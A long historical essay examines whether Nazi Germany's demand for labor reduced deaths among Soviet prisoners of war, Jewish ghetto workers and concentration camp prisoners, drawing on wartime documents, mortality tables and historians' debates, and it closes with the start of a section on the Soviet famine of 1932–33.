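In early October 1941, about one million of the 2.3 million prisoners the German army held were working behind the front. By the end of the year it had also released 270,000 prisoners, 260,000 of them Ukrainians, mostly to work on farms or serve as auxiliaries. Being useful gave these men a way out of the camps, but the army generally did not release ethnic Russians, who could have done the same farm work.

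### The ration cut and the order to use the prisoners

| Date | Decision | What happened in the camps |
|---|---|---|
| July 1941 | No general ration; one division gives 300 grams of bread and 20 grams of groats a day | Prisoners live in open fields |
| August | First general ration, with 2,200 calories for prisoners who work | A camp at Roslavl issues 200 to 250 grams of bread |
| 21 October | Ration for prisoners who do not work cut by 27 percent, to about 1,490 calories | Almost 5,000 prisoners die each day that month |
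| 31 October | Hitler orders large-scale use of prisoners in war industry | Deaths go on rising |
| 7 November | Göring issues guidelines for their work | Officials note daily losses from hunger and lack of shelter |
| 13 November | Quartermaster General Wagner says that prisoners who do not work must starve | Many camps do not deliver even the reduced ration |
| 2 December | Army raises rations | Nearly a fifth of the prisoners in Germany die in December |
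| January 1942 | Hitler authorizes better treatment | Typhus closes many camps |
| 24 March | High command issues milder rules | Only 187,000 are at work in Germany |
| June | New rules for feeding and moving fresh captives | Conditions improve until the next winter |

In July the ration of bread and groats came to about 750 calories a day, far less than a man needs lying still. In September the Economic Staff East asked to cut the meat ration even for prisoners at work, while reporting that many of them would probably not survive the winter. Backe and Göring pressed for harsher treatment of both prisoners and civilians. The army's leaders had wanted to keep the prisoners at least minimally fed, but they gave way in October.

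Ten days after the cut, Hitler reversed his position on using the prisoners' labor. The war had lasted longer than planned, and German factories could not count on getting soldiers back from the front. Keitel (1941), chief of the armed forces high command, passed on the decision in *Instructions for the use of Russian prisoners of war* and added that "the prerequisite for production is adequate nourishment". The high command thus acknowledged in writing, while the prisoners were starving, that it needed them and would have to feed them.

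*Memorandum of a discussion of the use of foreign workers* (1941) records Göring's guidelines from a week later, which called for Soviet prisoners to work in coal mines, railway workshops and tank factories. He urged speed because the "mass of manpower is decreasing daily by losses", which he attributed to lack of food and shelter. Göring had just helped bring about the ration cut that was killing these prisoners. The notes suggest feeding them cats and horses.

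Eduard Wagner, the army's quartermaster general, was responsible for supplying the front and for the prisoners behind it. On 13 November he met the chiefs of staff of the eastern armies at Orsha, in Belarus. Army Group Center objected that every prisoner was a potential worker. According to one participant's notes, Wagner replied that non-working prisoners in the camps "have to starve" (*haben zu verhungern*).

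He was speaking of more than half the prisoners. He also divided them by whether they had a job rather than by whether they were fit to work, and many had no job only because nobody had organized one for them. A few weeks on the lower ration then made these men unfit, much as a missed quota did in the Gulag, and used up the labor reserve that Hitler had just ordered his officials to draw on.

### Why the order did not save them

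In mid-November 1941 the army ordered temporary extra food for weakened prisoners who seemed likely to recover, and on 2 December it raised the general rations, with the food to be taken from Soviet civilians. But the economic offices that controlled the food did not deliver it. Pohl finds that only the camps in Estonia received the full amounts. The armies were short of trucks and trains, and prisoners' food had low priority on those they had. At Gomel, in Belarus, a camp doctor later recalled that prisoners got 200 to 300 grams of bread mixed with sawdust and one bowl of thin soup a day until March.

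By then lice were spreading typhus through men who had no way to wash. Each army group was supposed to send 40,000 prisoners to Germany by April 1942, but most of its camps had epidemics and could not send anyone. So the number of prisoners reaching Germany probably fell after Hitler asked for more. Many of those who left died on the way. Russian estimates put deaths on the marches and trains at 200,000 to 250,000, though nobody has checked them in detail.

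The need for guards also limited how many prisoners could work. Keitel's order allowed the work only in closed camps with enough guards to protect the German population. In his guidelines, Göring ruled out employing prisoners individually, even on farms, and noted that barbed wire was hard to get. A factory that could not take a whole gang therefore had little use for a skilled fitter. The army brought about 500,000 Soviet prisoners to Germany in 1941, but only about 225,000 of them went to work.

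The offices that needed workers did not control the food. Seraphim (1941), a professor attached to the armaments inspectorate in Ukraine, warned in a report of 2 December that if Germany shot the Jews, let the prisoners die and starved the cities, nobody would be left to "produce economic values here". The inspector sent the report privately to General Thomas in Berlin because he expected no result from official channels.

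Inside the camps, the shortage led many commandants to separate men who could still work from men they expected to die. In January 1942, a German officer at Stalino, now Donetsk, opened a barrack for the "conditionally fit" and found men packed so tightly that nobody could lie down. At Roslavl, guards removed more than 16,000 bodies in the eight days from 26 December, according to figures from the camp administration.

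Prisoners with jobs had a better chance of surviving because they got more food, but it is hard to tell how much better. Nearly all the prisoners were men of military age, so age distorts the comparison between workers and non-workers less than it would in a famine. But the camps gave jobs to those who were still healthy, who would have died more slowly anyway. In some places work offered no protection. In October 1941 the concentration camps took about 25,000 Soviet prisoners for construction. Auschwitz registered roughly 10,000 of them, and about 660 were alive the following March.

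### Who was left by the spring of 1942

*Treatment of Prisoners of War* (1945), an American translation of minutes from a meeting at the German propaganda ministry on 27 March 1942, gives the military's count of Soviet prisoners. Hitler had announced 3.8 million, but a check had found only 3.4 million. On 1 February, 364,000 were alive behind the front and 685,000 were available in camps farther back, including 323,000 in Germany. The army had released 280,000. That leaves about 2.07 million, most of whom had died and some of whom had escaped.

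Werner Mansfeld, who ran labor allocation for Göring's Four Year Plan, complained in February 1942 that only 1.1 million of 3.9 million Soviet prisoners were left. Half a million had died between November and January alone, and he thought it absurd to load workers into unheated freight cars and unload corpses. His figure for survivors is close to the military's count. Pohl gives the same number for prisoners still working in February, which seems too high, since almost every living prisoner would have had to be working.

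Other officials were also finding that few prisoners were available for work. In a letter of 3 February to the mine owners of the Ruhr, the Regional Labor Office of Westphalia explained that a commission on prisoner labor had not yet met because the meeting might produce fewer prisoners than the commission had members (*Allocation of Soviet prisoners of war*, 1942). Gaertner, the office's president, saw no prospect of a substantial number. At the end of the month Rosenberg, by then minister for the occupied east, protested to Keitel about the prisoners' maltreatment, writing that only several hundred thousand of 3.6 million could still work fully (*Rosenberg Letter to Keitel Concerning Maltreatment of USSR Prisoners of War*, 1942).

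These officials had their own motives. Rosenberg was blaming the army, while the general who gave the figures in March blamed the Soviets for destroying food and leaving their encircled troops unfed for up to 22 days. The general also denied that epidemics had mattered and counted only 1,300 typhus deaths in February. Gaertner had written that typhus was killing 15,000 prisoners a day until recently. At that rate, deaths in one month would nearly have equaled Mansfeld's total for three months, so Gaertner's figure must reflect a short peak or be an exaggeration. The general's figure is harder to believe, because a doctor could record a starving man with typhus as dead of exhaustion.

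### Why deaths fell

Mansfeld's figure of half a million deaths in three months, during which the number of prisoners fell from about 1.6 million to 1.1 million, implies that about 13 percent died each month. By the summer of 1942 the death rate was far lower. The need for labor is one possible cause, and the timing offers some support for it. Hitler authorized better treatment in January, the high command softened its rules in March, and individual farmers could employ prisoners that year. The March meeting also agreed to drop a propaganda slogan that called the Russian a beast who must croak, because Germany now needed him fit for work.

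But deaths would probably have fallen even without the better rules. Daily deaths in the camps had risen as the temperature dropped, so the warmer spring weather helped. Typhus was also subsiding. Two thirds of the earlier captives were gone, which left more room and food for each survivor, and Pohl calls it macabre but true that the deaths improved the housing. Those who lived through January were also, on average, stronger than those who had died. These changes coincided with the better rules, and no record separates their effects.

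The winter of 1942–43 is a better test of whether the need for labor protected the prisoners, because labor was even scarcer by then. Yet mass deaths returned, though on a smaller scale. At Bobruisk, 2,600 of 3,500 prisoners were sick in the spring of 1943. Better rations and shelter, and the smaller number of prisoners, may explain why fewer died than in the previous winter. Cold and disease still accounted for much of the pattern of deaths.

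Demand for labor alone did little to keep Soviet prisoners alive in the mines of the Donets basin. On 1 July 1942 Hitler personally ordered their use there, with somewhat better rations. The plan called for 60,000 men, and about 48,000 had arrived by the end of November. Only some 12,000 of them worked underground, while the rest built barracks or were too weak to work. In November the prisoners were dying at a rate of 12 percent a month, about as fast as in the first winter. Many froze because their buildings had no windows. The authorities abandoned the plan in March 1943 because most of the men had died or fled.

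Kobylarz-Buła finds from reports and memoirs that prisoners on farms generally did better. Farmers and mine operators both badly wanted the labor, but farmers had food and could share it without permission. Rations in the mines depended on the same offices that had failed to deliver them the year before.

Between 1 and 1.3 million more Soviet prisoners died from the spring of 1942 to the end of the war. If Germany held about a million at a time, as it did in February 1942 and January 1945, about 3 percent of them died each month. *Forced Labor*, an article by the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum, describes death rates rising again in 1943 and 1944 among men doing heavy work. About 700,000 Soviet prisoners were working in Germany by August 1944, and the authorities did not raise their rations substantially until that spring.

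The museum's *Nazi Persecution of Soviet Prisoners of War* reports that 3.6 percent of the 231,000 British and American prisoners died during the war. Under the Geneva Convention, captured officers did not have to work, but Germany still fed them. Labor was clearly not the main reason the British and American prisoners survived.

### Civilians to replace the dead

Once the captures stopped, Germany could no longer easily replace prisoners who died. Slave owners in the British Caribbean had faced the same change when Britain abolished its slave trade in 1807, but Germany could turn to civilians in the occupied territories. Keitel's order of 31 October had already asked the army to recruit volunteers behind the front. In March 1942 Hitler put Fritz Sauckel, a Nazi party regional chief, in charge of labor, and Sauckel set quotas for the occupied territories. Some people volunteered at first,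 often because they were hungry. After workers wrote home about the camps, few people volunteered, and police and soldiers seized people in villages, markets and cinemas.

About 1.4 million Soviet civilians reached Germany by the end of 1942, and about 2.8 million during the whole war. They wore a badge marked *OST* and at first lived behind barbed wire. Within days of taking office, Sauckel wanted the wire removed, presumably to get more work out of them. Until late 1942 the authorities sent the seriously ill and the pregnant back east, which kept the unproductive off German rations. *Present Status of the question of Eastern Laborers*, an official report from September 1942, describes the arrival of millions of these workers as important for both armaments and food.

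Far more of the civilians survived than of the prisoners, although industry used both groups for much the same work. The civilians had arrived healthier and had not first spent months starving in a field. The roundups required police and drove villagers to the partisans, problems that the prisoners' deaths had not seemed to cause. Even so, by supplying other workers, the roundups weakened any reason to spend scarce food on saving a sick prisoner.

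### The dispute over intent

Christian Streit's *Keine Kameraden* (1978), the book that opened the modern debate, traced the deaths to decisions by military leaders who had accepted Hitler's ideological war and gave these prisoners the lowest priority for food. Gerlach goes further and treats the October ration cut as a decision to kill the prisoners who could not work. Kay also regards the deaths as deliberate mass killing, pointing out that the army captured no more men than it had expected, so surprise cannot explain the lack of food and shelter.

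Christian Hartmann gives more weight to the breakdown of supply after the autumn encirclements and to differences between camps, where some commandants tried to get more food. Babette Quinkert stresses that the authorities wanted security, food and labor at once and could not have all three. Kobylarz-Buła similarly describes a conflict between offices that wanted workers and offices that supported extermination, and concludes that this conflict harmed both the prisoners and the German economy.

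Part of the disagreement comes from treating all the prisoners as one case. Police and soldiers shot those they identified as Jews or political officers, regardless of what work they could do. Estimates of those shot as political enemies range from 40,000 to 120,000, and about 50,000 Jewish soldiers were shot. The aim was to eliminate these groups, and the need for labor had almost no influence on the shootings in 1941.

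Hartmann's case about the much larger number who starved is strongest for November and December, when the army ordered more food and could not or would not get it to the camps. It is weaker for October, when the army ordered a lower ration knowing that men were already dying. Wagner's remark shows that he foresaw and accepted the deaths of those without work. It does not show that he wanted every prisoner dead, and three days later his office ordered extra food for weakened men who might recover. But transport failures cannot explain why, as Rosenberg complained to Keitel, most commandants forbade local people to feed the prisoners, since that food needed no German trucks. At Roslavl a new commandant had guards fire on women who threw food over the fence.

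## Jewish workers and concentration camp prisoners under Nazi rule: labor use against extermination

Soviet prisoners who survived the winter of 1941–42 became somewhat safer once Germany wanted their labor. For Jews, the same labor shortage coincided with a decision to kill all of them, which took shape between the summer of 1941 and the spring of 1942. From then on, officials who needed Jewish workers had to ask for exceptions to a policy that Hitler and Himmler regarded as settled.

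### Ghettos that had to pay for their food

German officials set up the first ghettos in Poland before that decision. Michman (2024) quotes Christopher Browning's finding that the central authorities did not plan them as a step toward mass murder. Browning's *The Origins of the Final Solution* (2004) calls them "warehouses" for people the occupiers had failed to expel. The occupiers disagreed about whether the Jews in them should work or starve, but they all wanted Jewish property and labor and fought over who would get them.

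In June 1940 Friedrich Krüger, the head of the SS and police in the part of Poland under Hans Frank, handed control of Jewish labor to Frank's labor office. In his letter, published as *The passing of the Jewish labour organisation* (Krüger, 1940), he mentioned the growing need for workers. The head of the labor office, Max Frauendorfer, then ordered employers to pay Jews 80 percent of a Polish worker's wage, because the Jewish councils had run out of money to support forced workers. Many employers resented paying for labor they had been getting free. Around Puławy the army preferred to hire Poles at the full wage. Near Jasło, road builders refused to pay even 80 percent, partly because Jews were by then too hungry to do the work. Employers thus treated the effects of hunger as a reason not to pay for food.

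Officials in Łódź, which Germany had annexed, planned to trade food for the Jews' valuables and then deport them. Frank refused to take them, so in October 1940 the city decided to keep the ghetto. The Holocaust Historical Society's *Łódź (Litzmannstadt)* reports that the city approved a loan of 3 million Reichsmarks for food and workshops, set rations at prison level and allowed extra food only for the most productive workers. By 1943 about 80,000 people were working in the ghetto. The World Peace Foundation estimates that hunger and disease killed about 45,000 people there, so a ghetto run for its output could still starve a large part of its population.

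In Warsaw, the officials who wanted the ghetto to produce goods had won the argument in April 1941, and by mid-1942 there were signs that their policy was working. Employment rose from 50,000–60,000 in September 1941 to 80,000–95,000 the following June. Official reports cited in Browning's *Nazi Ghettoization Policy in Poland* (1986) show new typhus cases falling from 1,971 in December 1941 to 67 in July 1942. On 22 July the Germans began deporting the ghetto's inhabitants to the Treblinka death camp, and within two months they had sent about 265,000 people there. Raul Hilberg warned that figures on the ghetto's output have a "seductive effect" on historians. Browning agrees that output could not have changed the decision to kill, but thinks most of the inhabitants would have survived if the Germans had not deported them. The fall in typhus cases supports this, though many of the weakest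 people had already died by then.

### "Economic considerations" in the documents of 1941 and 1942

In the occupied Soviet Union, the killing started while local offices still depended on Jewish craftsmen. Karl Jäger's SS unit killed 137,346 people in and around Lithuania by 1 December 1941. In his report, Jäger complained that the army and the civil administration had prevented him from killing the last 34,500 Jews there, who were workers and their families.

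In November 1941 Hinrich Lohse, the governor of the Baltic region, asked Rosenberg's ministry whether he should have all Jews killed regardless of age, sex and economic interest, such as the army's interest in skilled armaments workers. Otto Bräutigam, an official at the ministry, replied on 18 December that economic considerations should in principle play no part, and that Lohse should take any further questions to the SS. The reply did not lead to the immediate killing of the workers in Lithuania, but it let the SS decide how long they would live.

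Reinhard Heydrich, the head of the security police, told the Wannsee conference on 20 January 1942 that able-bodied Jews would build roads in the east, in columns separated by sex, and that many would drop out "through a process of natural reduction". He said the survivors would be the toughest and could become the seed of a Jewish revival, so the SS would have to deal with them "appropriately", which meant killing them. The minutes contain nothing about what would happen to those who could not work at all.

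At the Wannsee Conference, Erich Neumann, from Göring's Four-Year Plan office, wanted to keep Jews in essential war industries until replacements were available, and Heydrich replied that he was not deporting such workers at that time. Josef Bühler, Hans Frank's deputy in the General Government, asked for the killing to start there, claiming that most of its 2.5 million Jews were unfit for work. The SS worked Jews to death on a highway through Ukraine, but it killed most of the Jews under its control without putting them to work.

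### General von Gienanth's protest

On 19 July 1942 Himmler ordered that no Jews remain in Frank's territory after 31 December except in five collection camps, and that all work by Jews elsewhere end or move to those camps (*The "Final Solution"*, 1942). The historian Andrej Angrick writes that this threatened to lead to an impasse. The SS had already taken back control of Jewish labor from Frauendorfer's office in June.

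Food also influenced the timing. Germany was demanding larger grain deliveries from Frank's territory that summer, and on 24 August Frank's officials removed 1.2 million of 1.5 million Jews from their food budget, keeping only the 300,000 who worked for Germany.

General Curt von Gienanth, the army's commander in the territory, used the same figure in a protest he sent to the high command on 18 September. He wrote in his memorandum, *The Removal of the Jews From Industrial Production* (the translation spells his name "Ginant"), that Jews made up 300,000 of just over a million industrial workers and that about 100,000 of these Jews were skilled. Jews made up 22,000 of the 22,700 people who reconditioned uniforms in private firms. Without Jewish workers, the army's workshops would repair about 2,500 fewer vehicles a month. The police would first have to catch replacements, who would then need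 several months to a year of training.

Gienanth accepted in the memorandum that the policy was to remove Jews from work as fast as possible without harming military production, and he asked only for time. The memorandum is good evidence that the army needed these workers, because it contains numbers from individual factories and because a general had little to gain by sending it. Gienanth had lost his post by the time Himmler replied.

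In his reply of 9 October 1942, quoted in *Jewish Labor during the Holocaust*, Himmler threatened "ruthless steps" against anyone who used armaments needs as a pretext for protecting Jews. Tailors, furriers and shoemakers were to go to concentration camps at once and fill the army's orders there. Jews in real armaments work would move first to separate factory halls, then to closed enterprises, and finally to a few large camps in the east, while Poles took their places. Himmler wrote that "there, too", the Jews would "some day" disappear, as Hitler wished. The army thus obtained only a delay.

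### How long work kept people alive

The table counts the time people gained from the point when the Germans killed their neighbors who had no work.

| Group | Number | What happened to them | Time gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers and families in Lithuania | 34,500 in December 1941 | Germans closed the Vilnius ghetto in September 1943, Kaunas and Šiauliai in July 1944 | 21 to 31 months |
| Łódź ghetto after September 1942 | About 90,000 | Most went to Auschwitz in August 1944 | About 23 months |
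| Jewish workers in camps around Lublin | About 42,000 | SS and police shot them in November 1943 | About 14 months for those from Warsaw |
| Hungarian Jews selected for work | About 110,000 | SS sent them to camps from May 1944 | Up to 12 months, until the war ended |

In the Łódź ghetto, survival through 1942 depended on the ability to work. Holocaust Controversies' *Mass Killing Unit of Warthegau* (2017) uses the ghetto's records to count about 70,000 people deported that year to Kulmhof (Chełmno), where the SS killed them in gas vans. In September the Germans took about 15,700 of them, people classed as sick or unfit, along with the old and nearly all the small children. Parents' work did not protect children under ten. In October the Jewish council, under Mordechai Chaim Rumkowski, reported that "all unfit workers have left the Ghetto".

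The Jews who remained in the Łódź ghetto after the deportations of September 1942 lived there almost two more years, longer than the inhabitants of any other large ghetto in Poland. In June 1944 Albert Speer, the armaments minister, tried to keep the workshops open, but Himmler told the regional governor to go ahead with the closure. By August the Red Army had stopped on the Vistula, about 120 kilometers away. Perhaps 5,000 to 10,000 of the more than 200,000 people who had been in the ghetto survived the war.

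Some writers have credited those survivors to Rumkowski's policy of making the ghetto indispensable. Baranowski (2010) quotes Marek Edelman, the last leader of the Warsaw ghetto uprising, who called this nonsense. The introduction to *The Development of Holocaust Research* counts survival through labor among the strategies of the Jewish councils that "all ultimately failed". Yet people who reached Auschwitz in August 1944 had to survive only three months until the gassing there stopped, and nine until Germany surrendered. Their work had kept them alive until then, and the Allied advance saved the few who survived after that. If the Red Army had reached Łódź that summer, the same policy might have saved tens of thousands.

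The killings around Lublin are harder to explain by calculations about labor. On 3 and 4 November 1943, SS men and police shot about 42,000 Jewish workers at the Majdanek, Trawniki and Poniatowa camps. Many of them made uniforms, brushes and other goods for the army, some in a company that the SS itself owned. A year earlier, Himmler had promised the army these camps as a guarantee of deliveries. In May 1943 Krüger had told Frank's officials that Poles could not simply replace the skilled Jews still at work. But Jewish prisoners had since revolted at Treblinka and Sobibor, and Himmler seems to have decided that camps full of Jewish workers were a danger. The SS had no replacement workers ready, and production stopped.

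In the neighboring district of Radom, Jews who made ammunition for private firms stayed at work until the summer of 1944 or later, and the Red Army freed several thousand in Częstochowa in January 1945. People's chances of survival therefore depended partly on what they produced and on how far they were from Lublin, where the SS was strongest.

### Hungary, 1944

Germany needed labor most in the spring of 1944, when it was losing the territories from which it had taken civilian workers and Speer's ministry wanted to move aircraft production underground. In April Hitler agreed to bring in 100,000 Hungarian Jews for this work, although Himmler had earlier taken pride in removing Jews from Germany. Between May and July, Hungarian and German officials deported about 430,000 Jews from Hungary, nearly all of them to Auschwitz.

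Of the Hungarian Jews deported to Auschwitz in 1944, the SS killed about 320,000 on arrival and kept about 110,000 for work, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum. The share kept for work was small partly because the Hungarian army had already taken many Jewish men of working age into labor battalions, so most of the deportees were women, children and old people. But SS doctors also sent healthy mothers to the gas chambers with their young children, because separating them would have caused disorder on the ramp. The demand for workers temporarily spared about a quarter of the arrivals but did not slow the killing of the others.

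### Concentration camps under the SS economic office

Most of the prisoners registered in the concentration camps before 1944 were not Jewish, and the SS had no general plan to kill them. In March 1942 Himmler put the camps under Oswald Pohl, who ran the SS economic office. On 30 April Oswald Pohl ordered that work must be "exhausting in the true sense of the word", set no limit on hours, banned long midday breaks and made commandants personally responsible for output. Within months, prisoners were dying at a rate of 10 percent a month.

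On 28 December 1942 Richard Glücks, who ran the camps for Pohl, wrote to the camp doctors that about 70,000 of 136,000 recent arrivals had died. He told them to reduce deaths because at that rate the camps could never reach the number of prisoners Himmler wanted. The figures below come from Pohl's report to Himmler in September 1943.

| Month | Prisoners | Deaths | Monthly death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
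| August 1942 | 115,000 | 12,217 | 10.6% |
| December 1942 | 88,000 | 8,800 | 10.0% |
| March 1943 | 154,200 | 12,112 | 7.9% |
| May 1943 | 203,000 | 5,700 | 2.8% |
| August 1943 | 224,000 | 4,699 | 2.1% |

After a year, 28 percent of a group are alive if a tenth die each month, compared with 78 percent at the August 1943 rate of 2.1 percent a month. The drop in the death rate followed an order that gave the need for workers as its reason, which makes it some of the best evidence that a need for labor prevented deaths. But the lower rate was still about as deadly as the Gulag in its worst year. The need for labor may not explain the whole reported drop, because Pohl had reason to please Himmler, the typhus epidemics of 1942 had eased, and new arrivals diluted the rate. The figures also leave out the people whom the SS killed at Auschwitz without registering them.

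Himmler applied the order differently to different prisoners. In April 1943 he restricted the killing of sick prisoners to the mentally ill and told commandants to find work that bedridden prisoners could do in bed. At about the same time, SS doctors at Auschwitz stopped selecting non-Jewish prisoners for the gas chambers but continued to select Jews, although the two groups often did the same jobs. The value of prisoners' labor changed the treatment only of those whom the SS did not already intend to kill.

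### Who paid when a prisoner died

Companies rented unskilled prisoners from the SS for four Reichsmarks a day and skilled ones for six. The fee was the same for eight hours as for twelve, so a weakened prisoner who worked twelve hours at 70 percent of normal speed was still cheaper per unit of work than a fresh one who worked eight. When a prisoner died, the SS usually sent another, and the company, unlike a planter who had bought a slave, lost no purchase price.

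The SS had little money at stake. Spoerer (2010), in *Forced Labor in the Third Reich*, notes that most of the rental fees for prisoners went to the finance ministry, which had no part in running the camps. The SS did gain power, since it controlled the last reserve of labor.

The chemical company IG Farben urgently needed labor to build a synthetic rubber and fuel plant next to Auschwitz, but it helped to kill the prisoners who worked there because replacing them cost it almost nothing. It persuaded the SS to let no more than 5 percent of them be sick at a time, and it did not pay for anyone sick for longer than 21 days. The SS took the sick back to Auschwitz and sent "fresh" prisoners. Of about 35,000 people who worked at the plant, between 23,000 and 30,000 died.

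The same incentive appeared earlier in a separate system of camps for Jews in Silesia. *New Perspectives on the Murder of Unfit Prisoners* (2026) reports that in December 1940 the state motorway company told the SS office running these camps that it would no longer pay for workers who could not work. The office began sending sick men home to the ghettos, and that month an official took ten from one infirmary to Auschwitz, where they died within days. Himmler ordered the killing of unfit prisoners in the regular concentration camps four months later. The article draws largely on survivors' testimony and court records, which are stronger evidence of the killings than of the company's influence on Himmler.

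Spoerer offers the rule of thumb that the more skill a job required, the greater a prisoner's chance of survival. Even simple factory jobs took weeks to learn, so when a trained prisoner died, the supervisor had to train a replacement. Prisoners who carried cement outdoors were easy to replace, and on average lived only a few months. To protect Jews from the SS, Berthold Beitz, an oil manager in Galicia, and the factory owner Oskar Schindler argued that their workers were hard to replace. Both men exaggerated how much they needed the workers.

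### Survival by category of worker

*Recent findings on forced labor under the Nazi regime* (Spoerer, 2002) classifies foreign workers by whether they could leave, whether they could complain with any effect, and whether their chance of survival was close to normal. The economic historian Mark Spoerer developed these categories with Jochen Fleischhacker. "Slave laborers" could neither leave nor complain. "Less-than-slaves", a term from the Nuremberg prosecutor Benjamin Ferencz, also faced extreme mortality. Slave owners normally have an economic interest in keeping slaves alive, but the SS guards mostly had none.

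| Group | Spoerer's category | Share who survived |
|---|---|---|
| German workers of the same age as the Eastern workers | Free by comparison | About 98% |
| Soviet civilians ("Eastern workers") | Slave laborers | About 90% |
| Concentration camp prisoners | Less-than-slaves | About a third |
| Prisoners at IG Farben's Auschwitz site | Less-than-slaves | 14% to 34% |

Spoerer and Fleischhacker estimate that 13.5 million foreigners worked in Germany during the war and that 2.5 million died, most of them concentration camp prisoners and Soviet prisoners of war. Spoerer counts 1.65 million people held in the concentration camps between 1933 and 1945, of whom the SS released about 100,000. At most 475,000 of the 714,000 prisoners still in the camps in January 1945 survived the war. Many of the others died on marches away from the front, when they were no longer producing anything.

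The groups spent different lengths of time in Germany, so the shares who died are not annual risks, but the gap between the Eastern workers and the camp prisoners is too large for that difference to explain. German industry wanted both groups and often put them in the same plants. When an Eastern worker collapsed, the employer lost labor and had to apply to the labor office for a replacement. The camp prisoners were under the control of the SS, which had set out to punish them, and its guards kept beating them after their superiors had told them to stop.

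### The debate over extermination through labor

Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, and Otto Thierack, the justice minister, used the phrase "extermination through labor" in September 1942, when they arranged to hand over convicts from ordinary prisons to the SS. The government had thus openly stated its aim, at least for these prisoners. By April 1943, nearly 6,000 of the first 12,700 or so convicts handed over had died.

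Hermann Kaienburg, who studied the Neuengamme camp, and Miroslav Kárný argue that the SS pursued this aim consistently in its camps. Their evidence includes Pohl's order, the death rates of 1942 and the many guards who kept killing prisoners even when it plainly reduced output. Falk Pingel objects that the phrase does not fit all prisoners. Jens-Christian Wagner argues that the SS exploited some prisoners and systematically murdered others, mainly Jews, and that the two groups overlapped little. He accepts the phrase as an expression of moral outrage but thinks it suggests a program where there were often improvised responses to the war. Marc Buggeln, who studied Neuengamme's satellite camps, found that prisoners' work there usually served a real purpose. Spoerer had already estimated prisoners' productivity at 30 to 70 percent of a German worker's, compared with earlier estimates of no more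 than 15 percent, and Buggeln found that it was even higher in some cases.

The fall in deaths in 1943 is hard to reconcile with a consistent aim to kill everyone in the camps through work, as is the lower mortality among women, who more often worked indoors, and among men on production lines. But Kaienburg and Kárný are right that the SS knew what the work was doing to prisoners. Everyone responsible knew that conditions in the Auschwitz construction gangs would kill most of the prisoners in them, which is enough for extermination through labor even if nobody had planned their deaths. For Spoerer, the question is whether work was a means of killing or whether driving prisoners slowly to death was the most efficient way to exploit them. The second explanation is sufficient when replacements are free.

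The choice between the two explanations matters less for Jewish prisoners, because the SS intended to kill them whether or not they worked. Spoerer writes that forced labor initially only postponed their death sentence.

### Ideology first, economics second

In *Labour and extermination* (Herbert, 1993), the best-known account of how the Nazi regime ranked these two aims, the historian Ulrich Herbert argues that racial ideology took priority over the economic use of victims. He argues that officials could exploit Jews before killing them, but that economic arguments prevailed only where they did not block the killing. Spoerer summarizes Herbert's wider history of forced labor as a contest between the security police, who defended the racial hierarchy even when it hurt production, and the armaments offices, who would improve conditions if output rose enough to cover the cost.

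Herbert was replying partly to Götz Aly and Susanne Heim, who had argued that economic reasoning was one of the causes of the murder of the Jews. In their account, economists and planners in occupied Poland helped bring about the murder. These planners blamed Poland's poverty on a "surplus population" and saw removing the Jews as a way to modernize the economy. Christian Gerlach also gives economics a larger role than Herbert does, particularly the food shortage of 1942, which he thinks sped up the murder in Frank's territory and decided which Jews would die first.

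Gerlach's argument explains the timing well, and the food decision of August 1942 strongly supports it. It explains less well why the victims were Jews, since Frank's officials also regarded many Poles as surplus but did not build death camps for them. The planners' calculations would also have spared skilled workers for as long as the war lasted, yet the November 1943 shootings killed thousands of them. Herbert's ranking accounts for both the different treatment of Jews and Poles and the killing of skilled workers.

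It applies less well to the millions of non-Jewish workers, for whom German leaders often gave up ideological rules to get more output. In a speech to SS generals at Posen (Poznań) on 4 October 1943, Himmler said that whether other peoples lived well or starved interested him "only to the extent that we need them as slaves for our culture". In the same speech he described the extermination of the Jews as a duty, and attached no such condition to it.

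## Famine under governments that lived on peasant labor

Nazi leaders wanted the Jews dead and accepted the loss of their labor. The Soviet government of 1932 and the Chinese government of 1959 depended on their peasants' labor and did not want to be rid of them as a whole. Farming produced about 40 percent of Soviet national income in 1928, and about 80 percent of Chinese people worked in agriculture on the eve of their famine. Grain from the villages fed the cities and paid for foreign machinery. Yet between 5 and 10.8 million people died in the Soviet famine of 1932–33, and between 16.5 and 45 million in the Chinese famine of 1959–61, most of them in the countryside. Both governments kept the cities fed and let farmers starve, whereas the Nazi Hunger Plan would have starved the cities and kept southern farmers at work.

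### The Soviet grain collections of 1932

Until 1929 most Soviet peasants farmed for themselves and could hide or sell part of what they grew. The government then forced them into collective farms, where officials could take the grain as soon as it was threshed. According to *The Causes of Ukrainian Famine Mortality, 1932-33* (Markevich, Naumenko and Qian, 2024), planners set quotas meant to leave villagers enough food to work productively. Planners thus accounted for the need for labor, but they assumed large harvests when harvests were shrinking.

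The Ukrainian historian Stanislav Kulchytsky gives part of the reason in *The Holodomor and Its Consequences in the Ukrainian Countryside*. The state took the farms' output almost without payment, so peasants neglected the collective fields and worked on their own plots. They also slaughtered or neglected animals they no longer owned. The number of horses fell by 42 percent between 1929 and 1932, leaving fewer to pull plows.

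| Ukraine's harvest | Grain harvested (million tons) | Grain the state took (million tons) | Share taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1930 | 23.2 | 7.7 | 33% |
| 1931 | 16.8 | 7.3 | 43% |
| 1932 | 9.1 | 4.2 | 46% |

The Soviet state took less grain in 1932 than in 1931, but a larger share of the harvest. That left each villager a little over half a kilogram per day, including next year's seed. The official food requirement was 0.78 kilograms. Markevich and colleagues calculate that villagers would have had 1.01 kilograms if the state had taken nothing. If it had taken only enough to feed Ukraine's own towns, everyone in Ukraine would have had 0.79 kilograms, and the other republics could have lived on their own harvests.

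Davies and Wheatcroft (2004), in *The Years of Hunger*, give more weight to the weather, arguing that it largely caused two bad harvests in a row, which left the whole country short of grain by the spring of 1932. But Broadstreet's *Stalin's Famine* finds that in Ukraine the weather does not predict how far the harvest fell, and that more collectivized districts had higher death rates. According to Markevich and colleagues' figures, Ukraine could only just have fed itself, so the poor harvest mattered but did not make millions of deaths unavoidable.

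In December 1932 Stalin sent Lazar Kaganovich, one of his closest deputies, to Ukraine. When an official there promised 85 percent of the grain quota by the new year, Kaganovich replied that "workers are fed on grain and not on percentages". He called for searches of villagers' homes and for the removal of grain that farms had stored as seed, saying it could be collected again later. Within months the government had to lend Ukraine seed. Officials also blacklisted villages that fell short, called in their debts and forbade them to mill grain. A decree of August 1932 punished the theft of grain from collective farms with death or ten years in prison. Ellman (2007) reports in *Stalin and the Soviet Famine of 1932–33 Revisited* that the decree had led to more than 200,000 sentences by the end of 1933.

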